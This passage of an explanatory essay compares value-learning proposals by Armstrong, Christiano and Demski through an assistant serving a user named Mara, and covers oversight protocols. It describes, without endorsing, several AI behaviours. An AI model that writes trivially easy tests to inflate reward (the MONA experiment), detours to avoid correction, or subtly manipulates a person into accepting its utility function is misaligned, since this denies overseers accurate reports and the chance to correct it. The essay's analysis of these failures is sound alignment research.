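| 4 and 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | Cancel |
| 4 and 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | Leave alone |

The action changes when the second weight passes 2.8. Only the weights of 4 and 5 agree with Mara's earlier ranking, in which staying at home was better than being made to go. An assistant that asked about attendance and compulsion separately could not learn this. It would have to ask at least one question that compared the two, which Armstrong's plan allows.

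How the preferences are combined also matters. Armstrong suggests that preferences about what sort of person one is may be more fragile than others, and in the robot example he combines them using something close to a minimum instead of a sum. If an evening counted as good for Mara only when she attended and did so freely, the assistant would leave the ticket alone whatever the weights were.

Armstrong accepts that designers could carry out the synthesis in many ways, and hopes that all of them would at least avoid disasters. For example, a strong preference that nobody be killed should outweigh any strange result from the rest of the calculation. That seems plausible for dangers people can recognise, but it doesn't help Mara's assistant, since neither treatment of her ticket is a disaster.

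Mara may also reject the finished utility function because a machine has told her what she wants. Armstrong worries more about this tendency in practice than about logical paradoxes. He suggests involving people in building the function, and says that an AI might even subtly manipulate someone into accepting it if the result were confidently known to be safe. That would be another way of making Mara do something, and one reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more.

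### If she thought about it for longer

Armstrong's function describes what someone wants at about one moment, including the kind of person she wants to be. It corrects for her false beliefs, but if she is selfish, the function will reflect that. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more idealised target, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. He was thinking of humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. If her preferences contradict each other because of ignorance or haste, reflection might remove the contradictions.

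Reflection could also remove contradictions in different ways depending on where it starts. Suppose Mara considers her three evening preferences one at a time, keeping each unless it contradicts those she has already accepted. Any two are consistent with each other but together contradict the third, so she drops whichever she considers last.

| Preference she considers last | Ranking she ends with |
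|---|---|
| Film over class | Class, work, film |
| Class over work | Work, film, class |
| Work over film | Film, class, work |

Mara reasons equally carefully each time. Real people can revisit earlier conclusions, which may make them less sensitive to the order. But this wouldn't help Mara much, because each ranking overrules exactly one of her preferences and she has no further reason to choose one ranking over another.

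If Mara's ranking depends on the order in which she considers the questions, "what she would want on reflection" has no single answer. An AI that chose which question she considered first would also choose her ranking, even if it never told her anything false. Designers could use only the conclusions that every order supports. This would be close to Yudkowsky's proposal, which restricts action to wishes that cohere, but it would leave all three evenings unranked. Designers could instead let Mara choose the order, but she might change that choice on reflection.

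Armstrong similarly worries that people who think for a very long time may drift at random until their values happen to settle. His formula uses all the comparisons at once, so the result doesn't depend on their order, but it produces a three-way tie when the comparisons have equal weights.

### Charlie Steiner's objections

Charlie Steiner prefers this plan to most proposals for value learning, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* he argues that it has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, until large models that learned their own features performed better. He suspects that value learning will also need bigger models and fewer designed steps. He particularly distrusts the use of meta-preferences, because people often give advice about how to reason about values that would be disastrous for an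 AI to follow.

Steiner doesn't think more computing power alone would be enough either. He thinks a system trained only to predict people would move towards more detailed descriptions of them, whereas values appear only at a fairly abstract level. One commenter replied that people care about biology, such as having a healthy body, and that an AI could express their values in lower-level terms. Steiner answered that the choice of terms matters once technology changes, because someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, but someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse.

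The same commenter observed that people's brains encode concepts differently, yet people manage to learn the values of foreigners. Steiner thought they do this by learning which concepts the foreigner uses, and that someone who had seen little of the foreigner's behaviour would do much worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that language models trained on text often use evaluative words appropriately and can do rudimentary moral reasoning. This gives some support to the commenter's optimism about familiar cases, but Steiner was more concerned about unfamiliar ones.

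The commenter saw the whole problem as one of generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway, and suggested that the system could look for every reasonable interpretation of what a person had said, invent cases where the interpretations disagreed, and ask her about those. Steiner replied that "generalisation" covers several different tasks. For example, a system that has learned to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary may still fail at 33. Even a system that generalised successfully might only reproduce human judgements, when the aim is to improve on them.

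The commenter then suggested that the system only needs to learn whether people classify the AI's own behaviour as desired or undesired, and called this essentially approval-direction. Mara's assistant would learn that she classifies cancelling her ticket as undesired, and it wouldn't need to calculate a weight for her independence.

Steiner's answer was that people give contradictory judgements about situations far from everyday life, sometimes to protect their self-image. An AI that asked about whatever it was least sure of would bring them the hardest questions and might treat their answers as strong evidence. He wanted the AI to model the person, including when her judgement is unreliable. The commenter argued that if nobody's judgement can be trusted, nobody can be trusted to build the AI. But one can trust Mara's opinion of a cancelled ticket without trusting her first thoughts about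 the distant future. The suggestion therefore works better for an assistant than for the kind of AI Steiner had in mind, which decides what happens to humanity.

A later plan, *New year, new research agenda post*, still aims to model people but calls for a principled method that includes their preferences about how they are modelled. Mara would then help choose the method, though the designers would still need an initial method to find out what she thinks.

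### The reasons behind a preference

Another commenter on Steiner's essay doubted that people have preferences at all, and thought they have only positive or negative feelings about mental actions. Steiner replied that every such description is an approximation, and should be judged by whether it helps an AI behave well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to think preferences are a poor choice. A preference only ranks one option above another, and leaves out why. Concepts such as health and honesty contain more information, because they evaluate something as well as describe it. Applying these concepts requires reasoning about a situation, not just detecting its features. To judge whether someone was helpful, for example, a system has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier.

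*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers treat this difference. Of the 94 papers it reviews on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The last figure is partly a result of how the papers were selected. The search started from four influential papers, most of them about training with human feedback, and covered papers up to 2024 that cited them. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into that kind of training.

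The survey also reported that 66% of the papers described values only thinly, without their social context, but pairs of readers agreed on this question 53% of the time. The survey is good evidence that the field relies on preferences. Whether this reliance causes problems depends on what an AI does with the preferences.

Knowing the weight of a preference but not the reason for it could cause problems for Mara. Suppose the assistant knows only that her preference not to be made to attend has a weight of 5. If she cares about making her own decisions, the assistant also shouldn't hide the film listings from her. If she merely dislikes sudden changes of plan, the assistant could cancel her ticket with a day's notice. The weight is the same in both cases, so the assistant needs to know her reason.

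Armstrong's plan keeps some of this information in its early steps, because each partial preference comes with a mental model. If someone wants "natural" products, Armstrong would look at what she associates with the word, such as health, tradition and low pollution, and use those associations in unfamiliar cases. But once her preferences are combined into a single utility function, it records how much of one thing she would give up for another, but not why. It also supplies a rate of exchange where she has none, as it did for the two jobs.

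## Approval ratings: choosing the action a person would rate highest

Mara's assistant needs an exchange rate between her career and her home life only if it has to work out which job would be better for her. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent avoids that question by predicting what its overseer would think of each thing it could do. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur, which chooses every action in two steps:

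1. For each available action, estimate the rating that Hugh would give it after thinking it over at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

If Arthur, the agent, thinks Hugh, his overseer, is equally likely to rate an action 0.6 or 1, its expected rating is 0.8. Hugh doesn't have to actually rate most actions, because Arthur only has to predict the ratings he would give. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once and still have time for other things.

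### Mara rates the assistant

Suppose Mara has a free hour tonight and the class starts at seven. The assistant predicts how she would rate three actions on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Action | Expected rating |
|---|---|
| Remind her about the class | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 |
| Book her a place without asking | 0.2 |

The assistant reminds her. It hasn't compared the class with work or the film, so it doesn't have to break the cycle in her preferences or decide which of her choices were mistakes. On a tired evening she might rate the same reminder 0.3, and the assistant would leave her alone. Her ratings on the two evenings don't have to agree.

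Mara also doesn't have to rank the job offers. She might give a rating of 0.1 to accepting either job on her behalf and 0.9 to asking both employers for another week, and the assistant would then ask for another week.

With approval ratings, her wish not to be made to attend concerns something the assistant might do, so it directly lowers her rating for booking without asking, even though she would like to end up at the class. The wish therefore no longer needs a separate weight. Armstrong's method respected it only when its weight was high enough compared with the weight of attending.

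A learner that considers only outcomes can miss such preferences. Another essay on Arbital describes a robot that is 60% sure its user wants an item delivered to his home and 40% sure he wants it at his office. One route home passes the restaurant where he is having lunch, and he would correct the robot if he saw it going to the wrong place. Suppose the robot maximises its current estimate, which values a home delivery at 0.6 and an office delivery at 0.4. If it avoids him, it delivers to his home and scores 0.6. If it meets him, it will go home 60% of the time and to the office 40% of the time, which the same estimate values at

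0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The robot will therefore take a detour to avoid him, although meeting him would guarantee the right delivery. An approval-directed robot wouldn't take the detour, because it could easily predict that he would disapprove. Christiano points out that a value learner can also avoid this mistake by treating what the user wants as an unknown fact that later observations will reveal, as in an assistance game. But Mara's assistant still wouldn't learn that she minds being booked in unless its description of the evening included who made the booking.

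### Three ways to define the rating

Designers still have to define "the rating Mara would give". Christiano considers three definitions, and which one suits a system depends on how many concepts the system shares with people.

If the system can answer questions in ordinary language, the designer can ask it how Mara would rate each possible action on a scale from 0 to 1 if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The designer can make the overseer better informed by changing the question, for example by supposing that she also has an adviser. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long time because prolonged thought might change a person's priorities, or even convince her that she is living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk are close enough to ordinary life to be fairly predictable.

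At the other extreme, the system may be able to judge only precise mathematical statements, such as whether a given algorithm returns a given output. The designer would then have to define Mara's considered rating as the output of a computation. Christiano has sketched definitions of this kind but is hesitant about them. He finds it promising that any progress is possible in such a hard case.

The assistant can also learn from examples. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating, then updates its predictions if Mara later rates that action or anything else it could have done. This method needs no elaborate definition, but the assistant learns to predict whatever ratings are recorded, and someone other than Mara might enter them. Christiano thinks the method might work with suitable caution but wouldn't use it when the stakes are high.

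An advantage of predicting ratings is that the assistant can check some of its predictions by asking Mara. It can't check a reward function this way, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour. But her answer on the spot may differ from the one she would give after a few hours' thought. Someone still has to decide whether she should rate actions when she is rested or when she is tired, which is another normative assumption.

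Her ratings may also be unstable, like some of those Ghafouri and colleagues examined. The gap of 0.3 between reminding Mara and doing nothing would remain after most shifts in her ratings, but a gap of 0.05 often wouldn't.

### A bridge that may collapse

Even stable ratings can lead to a bad choice if the overseer uses the scale carelessly. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99. Waiting has an expected rating of only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings would identify the better action in each case, but they don't show how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

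Christiano proposes two remedies. Hugh can judge the action by what Arthur knew when it acted, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Or he can scale his ratings to how good or bad each result would be, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excessive caution.

To illustrate the second remedy, suppose Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, waiting 0.995 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now rates higher, so Arthur waits. If Hugh had rated waiting 0.985, Arthur would have crossed. Hugh ranks the three results in the same order both times, so the order alone can't settle the decision. Arthur waits only if Hugh rates waiting above 0.99, the probability that the bridge will hold. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same comparison to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

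Expected ratings therefore need a cardinal scale over actions. Deciding whether to remind Mara also requires one if the assistant isn't sure how she feels. Suppose she would rate the reminder 0.8 on most evenings but 0.1 if she had a headache, and would rate doing nothing 0.5 either way. The assistant should then remind her unless the chance of a headache is above 43%. If she would rate the unwelcome reminder 0.4 instead, it should remind her unless the chance is above 75%. The threshold changes even though, in both cases, she prefers the reminder when she is well and no reminder when she has a headache.

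The first remedy reduces the need for a scale. If Hugh rates actions by what Arthur knew, and Arthur can predict exactly what he will say, only the order of his ratings matters. Hugh still has to weigh the 1% risk himself, but he can do so in any way, even one that violates independence, as many people do in Allais's case. Arthur then does what Hugh would have told it to do. Arthur needs the numbers again when it is uncertain about Hugh's verdict, which Christiano expects to be most of the time. He recommends using both remedies, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands which possibilities Arthur is considering.

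Developers who train language models on comparisons face a similar problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better wording on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 points each time, so it wins two of the three comparisons even though model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model a person would most prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a model trained on comparisons may still come close to the best available.

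They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected these amounts from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer per pair than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the comparisons. This suggests that the amounts contain information about how much people care, although testing on amounts favours the model trained on them.

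Using money still assumes a scale. The proof that this method finds the best model assumes preferences that meet all four conditions for a utility function. Mara couldn't say how much she would pay to have job A instead of job B. If a form required an amount, she would have to invent one, and the assistant would again record a preference she didn't have.

### Why judge actions instead of outcomes?

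Christiano's main argument for rating actions is that the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. In his two-box example on Arbital, suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely to hold the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An overseer who has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long will also favour box A, so the AI makes the same choice whether it predicts her verdict or the diamond's location. If she knows where the diamond is, the AI still expects her to favour box A with 70% probability. A problem arises only if she knows less than the AI, because the AI then has no reason to use its extra evidence.

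Rating an action takes far less reflection than judging a whole future, so people can do that reflection in practice, perhaps over a week and with help from existing AI systems. Developers can use the resulting ratings as training data. Christiano acknowledges that it is an open question whether people would be well enough informed after so little reflection.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal may instead work against its user and conceal the problem. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano compares good behaviour to a large crater. An agent that lands anywhere in it will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, which will eventually lead it to the right behaviour. Even with a very rough model of people,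 an agent can predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed.

According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that an AI might learn a general rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with slightly wrong values or beliefs built into it. An AI that applied this rule consistently might conclude that it should kill the user. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve of, so he asks how hard it would be for the AI to notice that the prediction was wrong, or at least uncertain.

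Ryan Carey raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that an AI that searches for the highest rating can find unusual actions where its predictions are badly wrong, although small errors may be harmless when an AI acts roughly as people do. Suppose the assistant's predictions of Mara's ratings are typically off by 0.1. This rarely matters when it chooses between a reminder at 0.8 and a booking at 0.2. But if it also considered 10,000 actions that she would really rate 0.5, with independent errors, the largest overestimate would put one of them at about 0.88, above the reminder. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for an assistant that chooses from a short list of ordinary actions than for one that searches widely.

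Approval-direction also requires designers to settle little in advance. An AI with a fixed goal, decision theory or set of starting assumptions about probabilities may never correct a mistake in them. An approval-directed agent can change any of these if its overseer would approve, and can look for flaws in its own design if she wants it to. She can also approve a different overseer, though one careless approval could give control to someone she shouldn't have trusted.

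An approval-directed agent shuts down if it predicts that its user would rate shutting down highest, even if it believes it could serve her better by continuing to run. In the assistance game, a system that is certain enough of its user's utility has no reason to defer to her, but an approval-directed agent that is just as certain about what is good for her still defers if it predicts that she wants it to. Christiano also suggests that in high-stakes situations the overseer should sometimes require a real consultation even when the agent already knows her answer, so that it also asks when it wrongly believes it knows.

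### Inferring values in order to earn approval

In *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital, Christiano argues that predicting ratings and learning goals are complementary approaches. He also considers three versions of the objection that predicting ratings is harder.

The first objection is that a goal is often the simplest explanation of what someone does, so learning goals should be easier than learning how to act in every situation. Christiano replies by imagining someone trying to win the approval of an alien overseer. That person could watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they want, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can use the same strategy, so over time it should earn at least as much approval as that strategy alone would.

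Christiano argues that ratings need not require too much extra data, because the agent can also use the plentiful information that already exists about what people want and how the world works. It needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants.

Mara wants to be at the class, so that hypothesis predicts that she would approve of a booking, but she rates booking without asking only 0.2. The assistant has to learn this exception from a rating, a complaint or its general knowledge of people. Christiano's answer therefore seems right for most actions but too optimistic for preferences about how the assistant behaves.

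The last objection is that people can't give good ratings to an AI much smarter than themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to get past this limit by pursuing what a person wants without reproducing her errors. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it's not yet clear whether it can work, and he would rather give the overseer an AI assistant.

Christiano argues against starting with inverse reinforcement learning, even if an approval-directed agent is likely to use it, because such an agent treats the inferred utility function as an approximation and can depart from it. For example, the assistant that assumed noisy rationality booked the class every free evening after Mara had chosen it over work just twice more. An approval-directed assistant could make the same calculation, predict that she would object to the bookings, and not make them. But this works only if it bases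 the prediction on something besides the fitted utilities, because otherwise it would expect her to be pleased.

### The weaker of agent and overseer

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, Arthur should make good moves, but it makes the moves Hugh would think are good. Christiano acknowledges this limitation and says that such agents have only as much foresight as their users.

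Several features of the procedure raise the limit. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can think for hours about a decision that Arthur makes in a second, with help from computers, advisers and hindsight. He can also rate smaller steps, such as which lines of play Arthur should examine next, and not just the final move. Billions of sensible small decisions might then add up to a player much better than Hugh, as long as his ratings of the steps are coherent.

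These features help only if a person can eventually see why an action is good. The program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that no human overseer could have predicted how strong the move was. In Go, the final score shows that such a move worked. But where the measure of success may be faulty, a plan that people can't understand might be a discovery or a way to exploit the fault.

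Their training method, which Lindner discussed, therefore keeps the limit on purpose. It adds human approval to each step's reward and never scores a step by what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on the hidden tests.

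The experiment shows that an overseer's limited foresight can prevent harm that takes several steps to set up. Limited foresight doesn't prevent harm when a single step looks better than it is, as when a model flatters the person judging it. Farquhar and colleagues also expected the method to prevent an AI from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

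The number of judgements required is another problem. In ordinary life a person considers several plans a second, and *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* estimates that a useful amount of work by advanced AI would involve billions or trillions of evaluations. Designers would need to train a model to judge in the overseer's place, and the essay does not explain what happens when the model's judgements differ from hers.

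### Overseers with AI assistants

Christiano's main remedy for the limit is to let the overseer use AI. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, the overseer, Hugh, consults the AI, Arthur, while rating Arthur's actions. Hugh also oversees the Arthur that advises him, with help from another Arthur, and so on. At first Arthur is a poor adviser, but as it learns from Hugh's ratings, the two together can judge slightly more capable versions. Hugh can take a few days to evaluate a decision that took the AI a few seconds, and he can delegate the work to people he trusts.

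Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a protocol with two learning systems, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out immediately.
2. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, a human operator reviews the proposal with as many AI assistants as she needs. They follow the same protocol, except that B can challenge every action they propose.
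4. The operator gives A a score of 1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B a score of 1 or −1 for the challenge. The system then asks A for a new action.

A learns only from the actions that the operator scores, so it learns to act as if she will review every action. If Mara's assistant took 500 actions a day, B would check about five of them, and Mara would see only the ones B challenged.

It is important not to demand too much of the person's attention. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action of an agent with long, complex tasks, and recommends closer review of risky or irreversible actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that people who must review too many requests begin to approve them automatically. When reviewers in that study judged how risky 125 agent actions were, their agreement was only 0.52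 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Christiano's protocol relies on three hopes, one of which is that an AI can explain its actions almost as well as it can choose them. This is demanding even for a drone, because it is much easier to train a drone to fly well than to train it to explain each movement of its motors. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* suggests that before any consequential action, an AI should have to make sure that a person understands the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. It might have to teach her the background and quiz her.

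Christiano also hopes that assistants will let the operator evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as they are, and that A can't learn to get high scores by undermining her judgement. Researchers have since developed related ways to help human judges, including having AI critics look for faults and having AI systems debate each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists both alongside Christiano's own proposals.

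The evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined judgements from more than 420 people with the majority answer from 20 runs of the language model GPT-5-mini. The combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. These results show that giving someone an AI doesn't reliably make her judge as well as the AI, but they don't rule out Christiano's protocol, which trains assistants specifically to help the operator. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.

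Most of these schemes divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that the schemes assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Dividing the judgement still helps if the parts are easier than the whole, but some parts may be just as much a matter of opinion.

Assistants would help Mara most by supplying facts. They could read both job contracts, estimate the commutes and explain what each action would probably lead to. This would improve ratings that were poor because she knew too little, but it might not help if she had no settled opinion. Suppose the assistant is considering whether to press her to choose a job before the offers lapse. She might rate this 0.7 if an adviser began with the salary she might lose, but 0.3 if the adviser began with her dislike of pressure. She would have considered the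 action at length both times, and the procedure doesn't specify which rating the assistant should predict.

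## Policy alignment: judging the assistant by the person's own beliefs

In Abram Demski's policy alignment, the AI takes whatever action looks best by the beliefs and values the person already has, without the adviser or the hours of thought. Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told Stuart Armstrong that an AI could learn someone's utility function, optimise it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. Armstrong challenged him to give examples, and Demski answered with the essay *Policy Alignment* (2018).

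He starts with a perfectly rational person, who has a probability P_H(s) and a utility U_H(s) for every complete state of the world s. When the AI has evidence e, it should take the action a that maximises

Σ P_H(s | the AI takes a on evidence e) × U_H(s),

added up over all the states. A value learner that knew the same utilities would instead maximise

Σ P_AI(s | the AI takes a on evidence e) × U_H(s),

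where P_AI stands for the AI's own probabilities.

Policy alignment can still use evidence that only the AI has seen, because the person can have a view about what the AI should do if it sees such evidence. Suppose the gym emails Mara's assistant that tonight's class is cancelled, and Mara hasn't read the email. She thinks 10% of classes are cancelled, and that the gym sends this email for 95% of cancelled classes and, by mistake, for 1% of the others. She therefore expects a correct email on 9.5% of class nights and a mistaken one on 0.9%, so she thinks such emails are right about 91% of the time. She would want the assistant to cancel her taxi whenever one arrives, and it does. Demski calls this policy alignment because the formula judges a rule for acting on evidence.

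Demski first called policy alignment "policy approval", but dropped the name because it sounded too much like Christiano's approval-directed agent. He thinks the two are similar in some ways but insists they are different. An approval-directed agent uses Mara's approval rating, which she can arrive at however she likes. Policy alignment involves no rating. The AI does the calculation for her, so it can find plans she would never have thought of, but it can only do this if she has probabilities and utilities.

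### Why choices don't separate beliefs from wants

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants without assumptions about their mistakes. Demski points to a similar problem for people who make no mistakes. For example, an agent might care only about love and ignore every sign that love isn't real. It would act the same way whether it was almost certain that love is real or didn't care what happens if it isn't.

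Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker discovered the general result, and Vladimir Nesov later found it independently. Take someone's probabilities P and utilities U, choose two numbers c and d, and replace them with

P′ = P × (cU + d)
U′ = U / (cU + d).

The numbers must keep cU + d positive for every outcome and make the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Mara is considering a new class, and thinks it equally likely that the evening will go well, worth 1 to her, or badly, worth −1. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, her description changes as follows:

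| | Goes well | Goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability and utility | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and −1 |
| New probability and utility | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.25 and −2 |

Multiplying each probability by its utility gives the same result as before, 0.5 for a good evening and −0.5 for a bad one. An option with an expected utility of V under the first description has an expected utility of V / (0.5V + 1) under the second. The second value rises whenever V rises, so her options stay in the same order and she makes the same choices. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she expects good and bad evenings equally often or is an optimist who dreads the bad ones.

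A value learner has to choose between the two descriptions of Mara, because it keeps her utilities and discards her beliefs. Suppose the assistant thinks the new class is 60% likely to go well, and staying at home is worth 0 under either description. With the first set of utilities, the class is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the assistant books it. With the second, the class is worth 0.6 × 0.67 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, so Mara stays at home. A policy-aligned assistant ranks the options the same way under either description because it keeps each set of utilities together with its probabilities. Demski's colleagues call such a pair a "probutility".

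The ambiguity depends on which preferences the learner can use. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could measure the distances between holidays in a person's preferences because they offered lotteries with known odds. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that such theories may require a person to rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the person ranks only propositions about the world as she believes it to be. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, observe that these preferences do not determine a single probability function. Her choices may not even reveal which of two events she considers more likely.

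The freedom would disappear if some outcomes were good without limit and others bad without limit, because only c = 0 would then keep every probability positive, and Mara's beliefs would be fixed. The assistant could also ask her how likely she thinks a good evening is. Her answer would settle the matter if she knows her own beliefs and reports them accurately, which is another normative assumption.

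One might still want the assistant to follow Mara's wants but ignore her beliefs, since it may know more than she does. Economists have made a similar proposal for public decisions, which would respect people's preferences about outcomes without relying on their forecasts. Broome's strong objection is that preferences about outcomes depend on beliefs too. Someone who wants to swim with friends has some view of how likely she is to get cramp, and how bad a cramp would be depends on how likely she is to drown. Broome doesn't think the objection is conclusive, because a complete possible world might count as an outcome with nothing left to forecast. But Mara chooses between a class and a film rather than between complete worlds, and her beliefs about both activities are already part of that choice.

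### A plan the person thinks will fail

Even if the assistant could separate the two, Demski argues that it shouldn't always act on Mara's utilities and its own beliefs. Suppose it finds a plan for her savings that gains her 10 points of utility if it succeeds and loses her 100 if it fails. The assistant thinks the plan is 95% likely to succeed, but Mara thinks it is 10% likely to, and there is no time to find out who is right.

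Value learner: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
Policy-aligned agent: 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 100 = −89

The value learner carries out the plan, but the policy-aligned agent doesn't. If the assistant's forecast is accurate, Mara gives up an average of 4.5 points by leaving the money alone. But the plan needs a 91% chance of success to break even. If the assistant is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, such plans lose her an average of 6.5 points each, and she can't check this beforehand.

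Demski acknowledges that a value learner might avoid the situation by setting up safeguards in advance, since people want a say in big decisions about their future. One commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI acts on its own forecasts but asks for clarification whenever the result strays too far from policy alignment. That seems sensible for most of what Mara's assistant does, but it wouldn't help here because the assistant has to decide immediately.

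A policy-aligned agent also needs beliefs of its own, because it has to estimate what Mara believes and wants. Demski thinks this is less dangerous, since the agent goes wrong only if it misjudges her. Suppose the agent can't tell whether she gives the plan a 10% or a 95% chance. If it averages over both possibilities, the agent goes ahead with the plan only when it is more than 95% sure that she shares its optimism.

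His other main example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory. A highly accurate predictor called Omega looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the AI for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays the AI $1,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $10. Someone who doesn't know the digit would want the AI to pay when asked, because a policy of paying risks $10 for an equal chance of $1,000. An AI with a million digits of pi in memory knows that the digit is even and refuses. Its owner, who knows no more than a hundred digits, wishes it had paid.

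Removing the AI's knowledge can cause a different problem. An AI that started out knowing nothing about our world might bargain with predictors in other hypothetical universes and serve alien values on Earth in return. Demski proposes starting from the person's beliefs instead. The idea comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its rule for acting using the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence. Demski acknowledges that the pi example won't persuade anyone who thinks one should never pay Omega.

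### Rohin Shah's lottery ticket

Rohin Shah thought one shouldn't pay if the AI knows the digit. He argued that if the AI knew the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket for him, even though he would object because he lacked that knowledge. Demski replied that this depends on how reliable the owner thinks the AI is. If she thinks it is usually right when it claims to know the numbers, she will favour a policy of buying the ticket, and a policy-aligned AI will buy it. If she thinks it is often wrong when it claims this, she has good reason not to want it to act on the claim.

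How much Mara needs to trust the assistant depends on the stakes. A £2 ticket for a £1 million prize is worth buying, in money terms, if she thinks the assistant has at least a one in 500,000 chance of being right. For the savings plan, that chance has to be at least 91%. Shah's example therefore makes policy alignment look more restrictive than it is, because such a cheap bet requires very little trust. The two methods are more likely to disagree when a mistake would be expensive.

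Shah also argued that all these examples show an AI optimising the right utility function badly. Demski answered that no AI can maximise utility directly. It has to maximise expected utility according to some set of probabilities, and those may be bad. He then imagined an AI that magically had perfectly accurate probabilities. Shah would be happy with that AI, but Demski wouldn't call it aligned, because people would have no reason to trust it and might reasonably want to shut it down. Shah agreed that such an AI isn't practically achievable and generally favoured approaches like Demski's, so they disagreed more about what alignment means than about what to build.

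Shah suggested that beliefs differ from wants in that probabilities change when a person learns something, whereas ideal utilities do not. This is true, but it doesn't distinguish the two descriptions of Mara. Under either one, she could hear that the teacher is excellent, revise her probabilities and keep her utilities, and both descriptions would still predict the same choices.

A harder question was how a policy-aligned AI could do better than the person it serves. A more capable AI normally helps by making better forecasts, but a policy-aligned AI has to use the person's forecasts. Shah pointed out that if the AI can improve its options by explaining a plan and changing her beliefs, it is aligned with something it can manipulate. Demski replied that an AI with more computing power can search for plans that are best by her beliefs and values, and can also rely on any algorithm she trusts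 more than herself. For example, if she wants a planning program to solve scheduling problems at work, and trusts it not to cause other problems, the AI can run it and tell her the answers. He conceded that she might trust the wrong program.

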